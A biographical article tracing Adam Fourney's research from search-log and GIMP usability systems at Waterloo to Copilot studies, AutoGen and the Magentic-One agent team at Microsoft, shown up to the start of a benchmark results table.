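# Adam Fourney: from human-computer interaction research at Waterloo to agent systems at Microsoft

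## Education and doctoral research at Waterloo

Adam Fourney is a computer scientist at Microsoft Research who builds and studies AI agents. In his recent work, an agent is a software system that runs on a large language model, observes its surroundings and uses tools to pursue a goal. A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on large amounts of text that produces text or code in response to a prompt. Fourney came to agents from human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computer systems and how to design usable ones. His doctoral research at the University of Waterloo in Canada, which he completed in 2015, drew on query logs, which record what people typed into a search engine and when. In September 2015 he joined Microsoft Research, where he worked on web search and intelligent assistants before turning to agent systems such as Magentic-One, a team of agents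 that divide the steps of a task among themselves. Fourney writes on his Microsoft staff page that he now explores how agents can collaborate with people. An online bibliography lists at least 64 papers under his name between 2007 and 2025.

Fourney's biography for a talk in late 2015 lists a bachelor's degree from the University of Ottawa, a master's and a doctorate from Waterloo, and two internships at Microsoft Research. His earliest papers were on computer vision and gesture recognition. The first, *Constructing Face Image Logs that are Both Complete and Concise* (Fourney and Laganière, 2007), presented a method for picking the best picture of each passer-by out of surveillance video. For his master's thesis, *Design and Evaluation of a Presentation Maestro* (2009), supervised by Richard Mann, Fourney built a system that let a lecturer control slides with hand gestures in front of a web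 camera. One of the researchers then used it to give 12 lectures to about 100 students. *Gesturing in the Wild* (Fourney, Terry and Mann, 2010) reported that the students liked gestures that highlighted a bullet point or enlarged a figure, but found gestures for changing slides less efficient than a remote control. Michael Terry introduced Fourney to HCI during this work and later supervised his doctorate.

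### Drawing a circle in GIMP

Fourney's doctoral thesis, *Web Search, Web Tutorials & Software Applications* (2015), is about feature-rich software, meaning programs with hundreds or thousands of commands. Most of its examples come from GIMP, a free image editor. GIMP has no tool for drawing a circle, so the user must first make a round selection with "Ellipse Select", then either trace its outline with "Stroke Selection" or fill it with "Bucket Fill". The goal of drawing a circle gives the user no hint of those commands. Donald Norman, a writer on design and psychology, used the term "gulf of execution" for this gap between a user's goal and the way the user must specify it to the system.

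Many people search the web to find out which commands they need for a task. They type something like "gimp draw a circle" into a search engine, read one of the tutorials it returns, then go back to GIMP and look for the commands. Fourney estimated that people ran nearly 10,000 Google searches of this sort between October 2009 and August 2010, about one an hour.

Users also repeat their searches, because many learn where to find instructions without learning the instructions themselves. Fourney cites an experiment by Ben Lafreniere and colleagues in which 16 people did tasks in GIMP and repeated them two weeks later. The participants found the right help faster the second time, and five attributed part of their success to remembering the search words. Experts have the same habit. Fourney and Meredith Ringel Morris had examined the browsing of 120 people who had recently answered programming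 questions on Stack Overflow, and found that 56% had looked the matter up before posting.

Fourney noticed a missing connection in the circle. Thousands of users had typed their goals into a search engine in plain words, but GIMP never received those words, and the search engine had no record of which commands the users ended up running. With several co-authors, he built three systems to connect these steps. CUTS studies the searches alone, query-feature graphs link searches to the commands that tutorials mention, and InterTwine also includes the editor itself. He was first author of the conference paper on each.

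### CUTS

In 2011, Fourney, Mann and Terry published CUTS (Characterizing Usability through Search), which takes the name of a program and produces a ranked list of what its users look up. Search companies almost never release their query logs, so CUTS approximates one from two services that were open to the public.

The queries come from Google's autocomplete, which offers up to ten completions when someone types the beginning of a search, based largely on how often other people have searched for them. CUTS submits "firefox a", "firefox aa" and so on through the alphabet, adding a letter at a time until Google has no more suggestions. It also places the cursor before the program's name to find searches that end with that name. On June 19, 2010, this procedure returned 74,795 different queries about the Firefox web browser. Fourney used a computer with no search history and cleared its cookies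 between requests so that the suggestions would reflect the public's searches rather than his own. The suggestions lagged a little behind events. Apple released the iPhone 4 on June 24, 2010, and the press reported its reception trouble almost at once, but the first suggestions about the antenna appeared on July 14.

Autocomplete gives no counts. For those Fourney turned to a Google tool that told advertisers how many times a month, on average, people searched for an exact phrase. It had figures for only 15,057 of the Firefox queries, because it left out anything below about 12 searches a month. For the other 80% he relied on a regularity in search data, where volume falls off with rank along a power law:

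v = α × r^(−k)

Here v is the number of searches for a query, r is its popularity rank, and α and k are constants that CUTS fits to the advertising data. CUTS must still estimate the rank of each rare query. "Firefox menu bar missing" was among the ten suggestions for "firefox m", so it was presumably more popular than the 2,362 other queries in the collection with the same beginning. CUTS ranks the rare queries by how many others each one outranks in this way. Fourney describes the result as a crude approximation.

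Next, CUTS separates people who need help from people who want to download the program or read a review. Fourney noticed that the phrasing of a query indicates which of these a person wants. He and a second researcher labelled 195 queries by hand, with substantial agreement. Of the queries phrased as commands ("gimp rotate text"), 90% sought instructions, as did 87% of those phrased as questions. All nine statements of fact ("gimp won't start") came from people trying to fix a problem. Nine is a small sample, but the pattern is plausible. CUTS applies these findings through simple templates that look for phrases such as "how to" or "won't".

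Finally, it groups queries that differ only in wording. It reduces each word to its base form, drops words like "the" and "my", and sorts the rest alphabetically, so that "lost my toolbar firefox" and "firefox toolbars lost" become one entry. This shrank the Firefox collection to 39,435 groups.

Fourney's first example is Firefox's missing menu bar. Users asked how to get it back in about 150 different phrasings, on average once every 32 minutes. He found a likely reason in the Windows version of Firefox 3.6. An option in the View menu hid the entire menu bar, including the View menu itself, where users would go to undo the change. Only people who knew the keyboard shortcut Alt+V could easily get back to that menu.

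Software developers also found such lists useful. In October 2010 Fourney presented CUTS at a meeting of the developers of Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. He had found nearly 130 phrasings of the question of how to use the "root" administrator account, which Ubuntu disables by default. A user who tried to log in to it saw only the words "authentication failure". Audience members filed a bug report about the message while he was still speaking.

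Fourney cautions that a frequent search does not prove that a design is at fault. People who find no good answer rephrase and search again, which inflates the count for problems with little help online. Press coverage can also affect the counts. Searches about the antenna of Motorola's Droid phones jumped in June 2010 along with those about the iPhone's, although the Droid did not have the defect. Programs that have few users or are still in private testing generate too few searches to collect. He proposed using CUTS to decide what to examine with ordinary usability tests, which cost more and need realistic tasks to start from.

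### Query-feature graphs

In the CUTS data, GIMP users repeatedly searched for features in words that differed from GIMP's own names for them. They looked for ways to make a picture "black and white" an estimated 560 times a month, in 70 different phrasings. GIMP could do this in at least three ways, under the names "grayscale", "desaturate" and "channel mixer". None of those names shares a word with "black and white", so a help function that matches words will miss them.

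Tutorials contain both the words people search with and the program's names for its commands. A page that ranks well for "gimp black and white" probably uses those words, and it has to name the commands to be useful. In 2011, Fourney, Mann and Terry used this to build query-feature graphs, which link search queries to the program's features (its commands, menu items and settings) with weighted lines. A heavy line means the feature probably helps with the query.

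To find the weights, the system adapts an existing method for answering questions from web pages. It sends each query to Google, takes the top eight pages, and cuts from each the 300-word passage that best fits the query, since a forum thread or a list of frequently asked questions may cover many unrelated subjects. It then looks for the names of features in those passages and scores each one:

score(q,f) = n(q,f) × log(|D|/d(f))

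In this formula, q is the query, f is the feature, and n(q,f) is the number of passages for q that mention f. |D| is the number of documents in a large collection of web pages about the program, and d(f) is the number of those documents that contain the feature's name. The logarithm gives less weight to names that appear in many of these documents.

A word that is rare in the collection can score much higher than a common word that occurs in more of the passages. In an invented example, the collection holds 10,000 documents, the query is "gimp black and white", and the logarithm is natural. "Desaturate" occurs in six of the eight passages but in only 100 documents of the collection, so it scores 6 × log(100), or 27.6. "Image" occurs in all eight passages but also in 8,000 documents, so it scores 8 × log(1.25), or 1.8.

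Fourney tested the method on 100 real queries, 20 for each of five systems: GIMP, Firefox, the drawing program Inkscape, the Chrome browser and Amazon's Kindle reader. He compared it with plain word matching, which ranks features by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.

| Measure | Query-feature graph | Plain word matching |
|---|---|---|
| Top result was relevant | 63% | 31% |
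| Top ten results covered a full solution | 77% | 46% |

The results varied a good deal by program. The top ten covered a full solution in 90% of cases for GIMP and 70% for Inkscape. Much depended on the input list of features. GIMP's list held 830 real commands, while Chrome's came from a file of all 3,088 text strings in the program, including fragments such as "And then click" that could appear in any tutorial. With 20 queries per program, each query accounts for five percentage points, so small differences between programs mean little. The gap between the two methods is much larger and appeared for all five programs. However, word matching is a weak baseline, since the graphs are meant to handle the queries on which it fails.

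Fourney sketched several uses for the graphs. A search box could turn a goal into a list of commands, and a tooltip could show what people do with a tool. By joining the graphs of two programs, he could also find one program's equivalent of a command in the other, matching Firefox's "Start Private Browsing" to Chrome's "New incognito window". He demonstrated these uses on real data, but the experiment measured the quality of the links and didn't test whether anyone worked better with them. The graphs also ignore the order of commands, so the answer to the circle question may list "Stroke Selection" before "Ellipse Select", which has to be used first. By the time of the thesis, Eytan Adar and colleagues had published CommandSpace (2014), which learns the same kind of mapping with a neural network, and had found that it clearly outperformed query-feature graphs. Fourney recommended it as the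 starting point for later work.

### InterTwine

A program could use a query-feature graph to find commands that suit a goal, but not to detect which tutorial the user has open. In 2014, Fourney, Lafreniere, Parmit Chilana and Terry published InterTwine, which provides that information. It consists of a Firefox plug-in, a modified copy of GIMP, and a small background server on the user's computer that merges the records from Firefox and GIMP into one history.

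When the user opens a tutorial, GIMP puts a hollow star beside every menu item the page mentions, and the item's tooltip quotes the relevant passage. A filled star marks a command the user ran on an earlier visit to the same page. InterTwine also adds information from GIMP to Google results. For a page the user has already visited, it shows pictures of the user's image before and after that visit, the time spent on the page, and the number of commands whose effects remained in the saved file. If the user undid or abandoned everything, it shows a warning instead.

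Users can also see the merged history, which resembles a chat window, with web pages on the left and GIMP commands on the right. As the user types, a prompt at the bottom suggests GIMP commands and the titles of pages already visited, giving weight to the open page, the current image and recent commands. Choosing a suggestion runs the command or opens the page.

A merged history of web pages and GIMP commands quickly fills up with irrelevant pages and failed experiments. InterTwine therefore links a command to a page only if the page mentions GIMP and the user scrolled or otherwise interacted with the page within five minutes of the command.

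Fourney developed InterTwine's design with 11 participants. Each first used ordinary GIMP and Firefox to put a thick black border around some text and to turn the background of a photograph black and white, working only from before-and-after pictures. They then repeated the tasks with the current version of InterTwine, which ranged from sketches to working prototypes, and Fourney revised the design after every session. In the first half of each session, participants would find a promising command in a tutorial, switch to GIMP, and almost immediately forget the command's name or location, even when the tutorial had said exactly where it was.

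Five of the 11 came back after 15 days to try the finished InterTwine system on one of the same tasks. All five thought they remembered enough to do it without the web, but none could. All five found the additions to the search results especially useful, and one said the system would make switching to GIMP from a simpler editor more likely. But one participant did not notice the stars until Fourney pointed them out, and another found the full history complex.

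This is good evidence that the participants liked InterTwine, but it cannot show that they worked faster or made fewer mistakes, because no comparison group did the returning task without the system. The five had also done the task before, and Fourney explained features to them as they worked, so a quick finish could have come from practice or from his help. InterTwine's main purpose was to help people find again what had worked for them earlier, but the early prototypes had not produced histories that Fourney could carry over, so the returning participants started with a fresh installation. With no record of their own work from two weeks before, they could judge only the idea of recovering it.

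### Model cannibalization and the search bar

Near the end of the thesis, Fourney considers what would happen if software companies adopted these ideas. If GIMP's tooltips, built from a query-feature graph, answered most of the questions that users now take to a search engine, users would stop searching, and the graph would lose the search data it learns from. He calls this model cannibalization. The graph needs new data because programs keep changing. Other researchers who reused GIMP's graph had already had to fix mismatches between the feature names in versions 2.6 and 2.8.6. Fourney left the problem unsolved, but suggested that later systems would have to learn more from what people do inside the software, the kind of activity InterTwine records.

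He also asks whether search might replace menus altogether. His precedent is Yahoo, whose search page in 1998 included a directory of websites sorted by topic. By 2015 the directory was gone, but the search box remained. Menus sort a program's commands in much the same way, and Fourney drew a mock-up of Microsoft Word with a search bar in place of its menus. The online version of Word had already added a search bar for its commands in December 2014, though it kept the menus. Fourney also cites phones and watches, which have little room for menus and whose owners were already speaking or typing requests.

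Fourney himself raised the main objection, which is that people discover what a program can do by browsing its menus, and an empty search bar gives them nothing to browse. He thought autocomplete and automatic recommendations could make up for much of this loss, but expected anyone who took the idea further to run into harder problems.

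## Search, digital assistants and design guidelines at Microsoft

During his doctorate, Fourney did two internships at Microsoft Research, where he could study search on a scale that was not possible at Waterloo. For CUTS he had approximated a query log from autocomplete suggestions, but Microsoft had the complete logs of its search engine, Bing. The internships led to two papers with Fourney as first author, one with Meredith Ringel Morris on programmers' question-and-answer forums and one with Ryen White and Eric Horvitz on searches about pregnancy.

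Fourney and Morris (2013), in *Enhancing Technical Q&A Forums with CiteHistory*, used a survey and browser logs to study the research that people do before they post technical questions and answers online. Links to that research help other readers, but people do not always include them. CiteHistory is a browser plug-in that makes it easier to attach the relevant searches and web addresses to a post. It also helps users find the same pages again, as does InterTwine, which Fourney published a year later. Professional software engineers who used CiteHistory for two weeks included more references in their posts, but the study was too short to show whether the habit would last.

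### Searches during pregnancy

In *Exploring Time-Dependent Concerns about Pregnancy and Childbirth from Search Logs* (2015), Fourney, White and Horvitz aligned searches by week of pregnancy. Counting searches by calendar date hides how they change during pregnancy, because pregnancies follow much the same schedule but start on different dates. They used 18 months of English-language Bing queries from tens of millions of people in the United States, who were identified only by number.

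A few people state their situation in a search. When someone types "I am 34 weeks pregnant and am having trouble sleeping", researchers can also date her other searches, since a query from two weeks earlier must belong to week 32. The researchers looked for the phrase "I am N weeks pregnant", with N between 4 and 42, and excluded uncertain versions such as "I think I am N weeks pregnant". They found 13,030 people this way and placed all their searches on a 40-week timeline. They used phrases such as "my 6 week old baby" to identify a second group of 8,535 new parents.

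Many searches clustered in particular weeks of pregnancy. Questions about whether the baby was a boy or a girl declined around week 20, when many parents find out from an ultrasound scan, and searches for boys' or girls' clothes rose briefly in the same week. The words "worried", "scared" and "terrified" all peaked around week 5, about when women get a positive test. Searches for "fresh pineapple" jumped near the end, apparently because many people believe an enzyme in the fruit brings on labour. Interest in pineapple, castor oil and similar methods rose in week 36 and peaked in week 37 or 38, although doctors advise against inducing labour before week 39. The logs do not record how many women tried these methods.

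The researchers could not contact anyone to confirm a pregnancy, but they could check the timing of searches. Searches for three standard screening tests fell in the weeks when doctors normally perform them. For instance, people searched for "nuchal translucency", a measurement used in screening for Down syndrome, mainly between weeks 10 and 14.

They then looked for pregnant searchers who had never announced their pregnancy. In their made-up example, Alice searches for "positive pregnancy test" in early April, "glucose tolerance test" in late September and "2 cm dilated" in late November. Each phrase suggests a stage of pregnancy, such as week 4 for the first and week 28 for the second. A line through these points rises by 1.017 weeks of pregnancy per calendar week. A real pregnancy advances by exactly one, so the system classifies searchers as pregnant if the slope of their line is between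 0.85 and 1.15, and uses the line to estimate the due date.

Ordinary line fitting worked badly, because some women mistyped their week and many newly pregnant women read ahead about later stages. The researchers switched to the Theil-Sen estimator, which takes the median of the slopes between pairs of points and still works when up to about 30% of the data is wrong. They also needed phrases that belong to a narrow stage of pregnancy, and scored each candidate by its information gain:

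IG(f) = H(week of the year | f) − H(week of pregnancy | f)

Here f is a phrase and H is entropy, a measure of how widely its uses are spread. Suppose people search for a phrase evenly throughout the year, but only during four particular weeks of pregnancy. With logarithms to base 2, its entropy is 5.7 across the weeks of the year and 2 across the weeks of pregnancy, for a gain of 3.7. A phrase that people use evenly throughout pregnancy would have almost no gain. The system kept the 300 three-word phrases with the highest scores.

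This method found 93,463 people, about seven times as many as had announced a pregnancy. Two of the researchers read 100 of the new search histories and agreed that the method was right about 99 of them, while the other person was asking about a pregnant Rottweiler. This check does not measure how many pregnancies the method missed. When the researchers tested the method on the self-identified group, with the announcements removed, the estimated due dates were off by 0.685 weeks on average, or just under five days. The error could be larger for other people, who may search less about their pregnancies.

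Fourney and colleagues published only totals about ordinary aspects of pregnancy, but they pointed out that the same anonymous logs contain searches about abortion, paternity and drug use. Microsoft's ethics committee exempted the study from detailed review because the data was anonymous and the work did not affect anyone's search results. The team still wanted researchers and the public to discuss which uses of such data are acceptable.

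### Questions about "this phone"

In September 2015 Fourney joined CLUES (Context, Learning, and User Experience for Search), a group at Microsoft Research. In a talk that year, he said his long-term aim was to study and design software, web search and online help as parts of one system. His next paper applied this approach to Cortana, Microsoft's voice assistant.

When Cortana couldn't handle a request, it passed the request to ordinary web search. Fourney and Dumais (2016), in *Automatic Identification and Contextual Reformulation of Implicit System-Related Queries*, analysed three months of these searches. Users often asked about the device they were using without naming it, as in "how do I take a screenshot". The answer depends on the device, and the search engine lacked that context. CUTS had relied on people typing "gimp" or "firefox" in their queries, but users had less reason to include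 the name when the assistant was built into the device.

*Automatic Identification and Contextual Reformulation of Implicit Device-Related Queries*, a patent application (Fourney and Dumais, 2017), explains how a system could detect queries about a user's own device. Some contain phrases such as "this phone" or "my computer". To detect the rest, the system looks at how people revise their searches. A user who gets unhelpful results for "how do I take a screenshot" may try again within a few minutes and add the name of the phone. If people do this unusually often after a particular query, it probably concerns their own device.

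To decide what counts as unusually often, the system compares two hypotheses. Under H₀, the next search is no more or less likely to mention a device after this query than after any other. Under H₁, the two probabilities differ. The system calculates how likely the logged searches would be under each hypothesis (L) and combines the results:

X² = −2 log(L(H₀) / L(H₁))

A large value is evidence against H₀, and the application gives 28 as an example threshold, which is strict. Suppose the log contains 100 uses of the screenshot query, and 1% of the searches that follow other queries mention a device. The screenshot query would pass only if at least ten of the searches that follow it mentioned a device.

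When the system detects a query that leaves out the device's name, it can fill the name in. "Can this device be a hotspot" becomes "Can this Lumia 950 be a hotspot", after a Microsoft phone of the time. If the query has no phrase like "this device" to replace, the system adds the model to the query. It could also use the operating system or the phone company, or run several versions of the query and merge the results. It could instead leave the query unchanged and move up the pages that owners of similar devices open most often.

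In the Cortana log, Fourney and Dumais found that these queries were common, that their method detected them with high precision, and that rewriting them substantially improved the search results. High precision means that few of the detected queries were false alarms, but the method could still have missed many queries about devices.

The method learns from users who have to search a second time, and fewer users would have to do so if the rewriting succeeded. It may therefore be vulnerable to the model cannibalization that Fourney described in his thesis.

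Fourney also returned to the idea of a search bar inside a program, as second author of *Characterizing Search Behavior in Productivity Software* (2018), led by Horatiu Bota. A PowerPoint user who types "crop" into the search bar may want to run the command or read about it, so the program has to determine which.

### Spelling, fake news and recipes

Many people type queries such as "recurring or reoccurring" into a search engine to decide which word to use. They rarely click on a result, so search logs give little indication of what they wanted. For *Web Search as a Linguistic Tool*, Fourney, Morris and White (2017) therefore ran two surveys of search users, one sent by email and one placed in the search results. Questions about language made up at least 2.7% of the respondents' queries.

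Fourney returned to large-scale records to study political information. *Geographic and Temporal Trends in Fake News Consumption During the 2016 US Presidential Election* (2017), with Fourney first of five authors and Horvitz last, used data from Microsoft's Internet Explorer 11 and Edge browsers. The researchers measured the share of users in each state and county who visited websites known for publishing fake news in the months before the election. Users reached these sites mainly through social media. The share of visitors correlated strongly with how an area voted, and the relationship stayed stable through the main election season. The researchers suggested that this could arise because people tend to have online friends who resemble them, and pass stories along to one another.

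This is a correlation between places, so it does not show how individual visitors voted or whether the stories changed anyone's mind. People may also have visited a site without believing it. The data came from desktop computers and left out anyone who used another browser.

In *Exploring the Role of Conversational Cues in Guided Task Support with Virtual Assistants* (2018), Alexandra Vtyurina and Fourney studied how assistants could guide someone through a task. Participants cooked from a recipe with the help of what seemed to be a voice assistant, but a hidden person was choosing its responses. Researchers use this method, called a Wizard of Oz study, to see how people would behave with a system that nobody has built yet. Nearly a quarter of the exchanges began with an indirect cue rather than a plain question or command. For example, a cook who says "okay, the onions are in" may be waiting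 for the next step.

An assistant that responds only to explicit commands would miss such cues. However, the study covered only cooking, and the hidden person could understand remarks that would have confused the assistants of 2018. The result shows what users do when an assistant understands them, but they may speak more carefully to one that often fails.

Alongside this work, Fourney studied accessibility with Morris and others. Their research at Microsoft included studies of how people with dyslexia search the web and of voice search for people who use screen readers.

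### Guidelines for human-AI interaction

By 2019 Fourney had worked on several products that guess what a user wants, sometimes wrongly. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019) gives designers 18 rules for such products. Designers are traditionally advised to make interfaces behave consistently, which is difficult with AI products because they can respond differently to similar requests and change as they learn. On Microsoft's list of his publications, it is the first paper he wrote with Saleema Amershi, a Microsoft researcher who led the project. Fourney was fourth of 13 authors, and Horvitz, whose earlier papers with Fourney had dealt with pregnancy and fake news, was last.

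The authors collected more than 150 recommendations from industry, research papers and public articles. They grouped similar ones and dropped those that were too vague, too narrow or not specific to AI. They also wanted rules that a designer could check by looking at a product's interface. This left 20 guidelines, which they tried out on real products and cut to 18. The final set follows a user's experience from the first encounter with a product to changes over months of use.

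One guideline is "Make clear how well the system can do what it can do". A dictation program might warn new users that it is less reliable with names, so they know to check them. Another, "Support efficient correction", applies after a mistake. If a calendar assistant books a meeting for the wrong Tuesday, the user should be able to change the date without starting again. "Scope services when in doubt" applies when the user's goal is unclear to the system. If a user says "remind me later", an assistant could ask for a time instead of picking one.

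To test the guidelines, the authors had 49 design practitioners examine 20 popular products, including voice assistants and navigation apps. The practitioners looked for places where a product followed or broke each guideline, and judged whether the wording was clear. They found examples across many kinds of product, and the authors used their comments to revise confusing wording.

The test is good evidence that designers can understand the guidelines and apply them to many products. It does not show that following them makes a product better, because nobody compared how users fared with versions that did and did not follow them. The guidelines can also conflict. An assistant that asks a question whenever it is in doubt will make fewer wrong guesses but interrupt more often, and designers could not learn from the test how to balance the two.

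Designers also have to anticipate mistakes before they can plan a response to them. *Planning for Natural Language Failures with the AI Playbook* (2021), with Matthew Hong as first author, Fourney second and Amershi last, addresses this problem for products that process speech or text. The authors interviewed 12 practitioners at a large technology company and found that many teams either built no early prototypes or tested only cases in which the AI worked perfectly. The teams had tight deadlines and lacked suitable tools, and testing errors realistically seemed to require a working AI model.

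The AI Playbook is an interactive tool that helps a team plan for errors before it has an AI model. The team answers questions about its planned product, and the tool lists possible failures and suggests how to simulate them. A voice assistant, for example, might not notice that the user has spoken to it, or might cut the user off mid-sentence. A designer can then act out the failure and see whether the user has a way to recover.

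Practitioners who evaluated the Playbook found that it encouraged them to consider failures as well as ideal cases. It also gave designers, engineers and data scientists a shared way to describe errors. The evaluation did not follow products through to release, so it cannot show whether teams that used the Playbook shipped products that handled errors better.

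## From code completion to teams of agents

In 2022 Fourney began to study GitHub Copilot, an LLM-based programming assistant whose users had to deal with AI errors many times an hour. When a programmer pauses, Copilot suggests code in grey text, from part of a line to a whole function. The programmer presses a key to accept the suggestion or keeps typing to reject it. Fourney worked on Copilot with Horvitz, Gagan Bansal, who joined Microsoft Research in 2022, and Hussein Mozannar, an intern from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Fourney's first study with Mozannar came out in October 2022, and Microsoft's list of Fourney's publications has no paper with Bansal before that month.

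### Where programmers' time went

*Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) examined what programmers do between one Copilot suggestion and the next. Fourney was third of the four authors, who presented the study at the CHI conference in 2024. Copilot's logs record when a suggestion appears and whether the programmer accepts it. If the programmer then pauses for ten seconds, the logs don't show whether they are checking the suggestion, thinking about other code or waiting for another suggestion.

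The researchers had 21 programmers at Microsoft each do a coding task with Copilot, which took 12 minutes on average. Immediately afterwards, each participant watched a recording of their session, which was split into segments at each log entry, and labelled every segment with one of 12 activities. One was "Prompt Crafting", or writing a comment or code to get a particular suggestion. Participants could also write in a new activity, but they did so only three times in more than 3,000 labels, so the list seems to have been adequate.

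Checking suggestions took 22.4% of the average session, more than any other activity. Writing new code came second at 14%. Participants spent 51.5% of their time on activities that involved Copilot, such as checking and editing its suggestions, waiting for them and writing prompts.

Participants sometimes accepted a suggestion before checking it. Some wanted to see it with the editor's colour highlighting. Others were receiving a function one line at a time and could not judge a line until they had seen the rest. Participants later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted unchecked, against 18% of those they had checked first. An acceptance rate counts both kinds as successes. The researchers therefore recommended measuring how many accepted suggestions are still in the code after, for example, ten minutes.

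Seventeen of the 21 participants thought Copilot had helped them finish faster. The study cannot confirm this, because nobody did the tasks without Copilot. The authors cite two experiments that made this comparison, with different results. In GitHub's experiment with 95 programmers, Copilot cut the time for a task by 55.8%. The other experiment, with 24 participants, found no significant difference. Eleven of the study's 21 participants had never used Copilot before, and regular users may spend less time checking its suggestions.

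### When to withhold a suggestion

A suggestion takes time to read even if the programmer rejects it. The 2019 guidelines had left designers to judge when help was worth an interruption, but Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion*, derived a formula for it. The same four authors presented this paper at the AAAI conference in 2024. They showed that a suggestion saves time on average only if the programmer's probability of accepting it is above a threshold:

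P* = (V + L) / (W − E)

Here V is the time it takes to check the suggestion and L is the time spent waiting for it. W is the time it takes to write the code after rejecting the suggestion, and E is the time it takes to edit the suggestion after accepting it. Suppose checking takes four seconds, waiting one, writing 30 and editing five. The threshold is then 5/25, so Copilot should hide any suggestion with less than a 20% chance of acceptance.

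The researchers could not predict these times well from the logs, so their system estimates only the probability that the programmer will accept a suggestion and compares it with fixed cut-offs. A first model makes this estimate from the code and the programmer's recent behaviour, before Copilot generates anything. If the programmer has just rejected 30 suggestions in a row, for example, the system can skip the next one and save the computation. When the first model's estimate is inconclusive, Copilot generates the suggestion and a second model uses its content to determine whether to show it.

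The data came from 535 Microsoft programmers who used Copilot for two weeks of ordinary work in Python. They saw 168,807 suggestions and accepted about a fifth. For programmers outside the training data, the second model predicted the decision correctly 81% of the time, only slightly better than a rule that always predicted rejection, which would be right almost 80% of the time. By a better measure, the model gave an accepted suggestion a higher probability of acceptance than a rejected one in 78% of pairs.

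The researchers then replayed old sessions to see which suggestions the system would have hidden. With cautious settings it hid 25% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 95% of those. It skipped generating about half of the hidden suggestions. With bolder settings it hid 53%, of which programmers had rejected 91%. But by the paper's figures, the bolder settings would also have hidden about a fifth of all the suggestions that programmers accepted, compared with about 6% for the cautious ones.

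GitHub built a minimal version of the filter into Copilot after the researchers presented their early results. A replay cannot show whether programmers would work faster with the filter, and the researchers called for a user study to find out. When they gave a similar model the activity labels from their earlier data on the 21 programmers, its accuracy rose from 62% to 84%, which suggests that the logs leave out a lot of useful information.

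They also warned against using acceptance to choose which suggestion to show. In one experiment, a model could pick any opening portion of the correct solution to each of 164 programming problems. When the prompt already contained some code, the model's top choice for at least 40 problems was only the first token, a word or fragment of code. People are more likely to accept a short fragment because it contains less that could be wrong, but it saves them less work.

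### AutoGen and the case for agents

Copilot proposed code and left the programmer to run it. With AutoGen, an open-source framework for multi-agent systems, developers can build agents that write code and run it. *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes agents that exchange messages and can each draw on an LLM, a tool or a person. In the simplest arrangement, one agent writes code and another runs it and sends back the output or the error message. The first agent revises the code until the task is complete. In larger groups, a manager chooses which agent acts next.

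Fourney was not a founder of AutoGen. He is not one of the 14 people who wrote the first paper, although they thank him in the acknowledgements. Qingyun Wu and colleagues developed the framework inside FLAML, an open-source project, and moved it to its own code repository in October 2023. Microsoft's *Contributing to AutoGen* page lists two of them, Wu and Chi Wang, as project administrators.

Fourney's documented work on AutoGen starts with AutoGenBench, a tool for testing agents that he and Qingyun Wu announced in January 2024. *AutoGen Studio*, by Dibia, Chen and colleagues, describes a tool for assembling agents without writing code, and Fourney is fifth of its eight authors. He is also listed first of 24 in Microsoft Research's January 2025 announcement of AutoGen 0.4, a complete redesign. That list begins in alphabetical order by first name, so his position does not indicate the size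 of his contribution.

AutoGenBench deals with two problems in testing agents. First, an LLM can produce different results each time. In an example from Microsoft (2024), a pair of agents attempted the same 16 programming problems three times and solved 14, 16 and 15. Second, agents change the computer they work on. If one agent installs missing software, the next may look faster only because it no longer has to. AutoGenBench therefore repeats tasks and runs each one in a fresh container, an isolated environment with the same starting conditions.

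Fourney (2024) made his own case for agents in *AutoGen Update*, a talk he gave in June 2024. He was interested in tasks that require a system to act, observe the result and plan again. His example, a question from GAIA, was how many nonindigenous crocodiles people had found in Florida from 2000 through 2020. To answer it, a system has to find a government database, search it, and add five reports of one species to one report of another. Fourney argued that teams of agents make such work easier to organise, because a developer can start from "which roles you need on your team".

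He called this approach a bet. As evidence, he reported that a team of four agents had taken first place on GAIA's public leaderboard in March, about eight points ahead of the next system. It had also more than doubled the best earlier score on the hardest questions. The systems also differed in their tools and instructions, so these comparisons do not show how much of the lead came from using several agents.

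### How Magentic-One works

The four-agent team grew into Magentic-One, which Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Magentic-One*, released in November 2024. Fourney was first of 19 authors and one of four research leads, with Bansal, Mozannar and Cheng Tan. The system has five agents. One of them, the Orchestrator, plans the task and directs the other four:

- WebSurfer operates a web browser. It carries out one instruction at a time, such as clicking a link, and returns a screenshot and a description of the page.
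- FileSurfer opens documents, images and recordings, but cannot change them.
- Coder writes programs and analyses what the other agents have found.
- ComputerTerminal runs the programs. It is the only agent without an LLM.

The Orchestrator keeps two records. It begins with the task ledger, listing the facts given in the request, facts to look up, facts to work out and educated guesses. Listing guesses separately lets the agents use information the LLM may have retained from training without treating it as established. The Orchestrator then adds a step-by-step plan that assigns work to the agents, though they don't have to follow it exactly.

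At each step, the Orchestrator answers five questions in the progress ledger: whether the task is complete, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should act next, and what that agent should do. The Orchestrator then sends the agent its instruction, reads the reply and answers the questions again.

If the team is repeating itself or making no progress, the Orchestrator adds one to a counter. The team can continue through two stalls, which gives it a chance to recover from small errors. At the third, the Orchestrator reviews what went wrong, updates the facts and guesses, and writes a new plan. All the agents then clear their working memory and start again. If the team runs out of time or attempts, the Orchestrator gives its best guess.

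Fourney, Bansal and colleagues illustrated the process in their announcement of Magentic-One with another GAIA question. It comes with an image of a Python program and a list of strings to run it on. The program's output is the web address of a second program, in C++, which the system must also run before adding two of the resulting numbers. After the Orchestrator has made a plan, the work proceeds as follows:

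1. FileSurfer reads the Python code from the image.
2. Coder analyses the code, and ComputerTerminal runs it to get the web address.
3. WebSurfer opens the address and copies the C++ code.
4. Coder analyses this second program, and ComputerTerminal runs it.
5. The Orchestrator decides that the task is complete and reports the sum.

Each step depends on the one before it. If FileSurfer misread a character in the image, for example, the first program might fail or produce the wrong address.

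### Benchmark results

GAIA has 465 questions with short answers that a computer can check. Magentic-One's score comes from the 300 questions whose answers the organisers keep secret. Fourney and colleagues also used AssistantBench, which has time-consuming questions about real websites, and WebArena, in which agents carry out tasks on imitation shops, forums and other sites. They tested one version of the agent team with OpenAI's GPT-4o and another that used OpenAI's o1-preview for planning and coding.

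| System | GAIA | AssistantBench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 6.7% | 16.5% | 14.9% |
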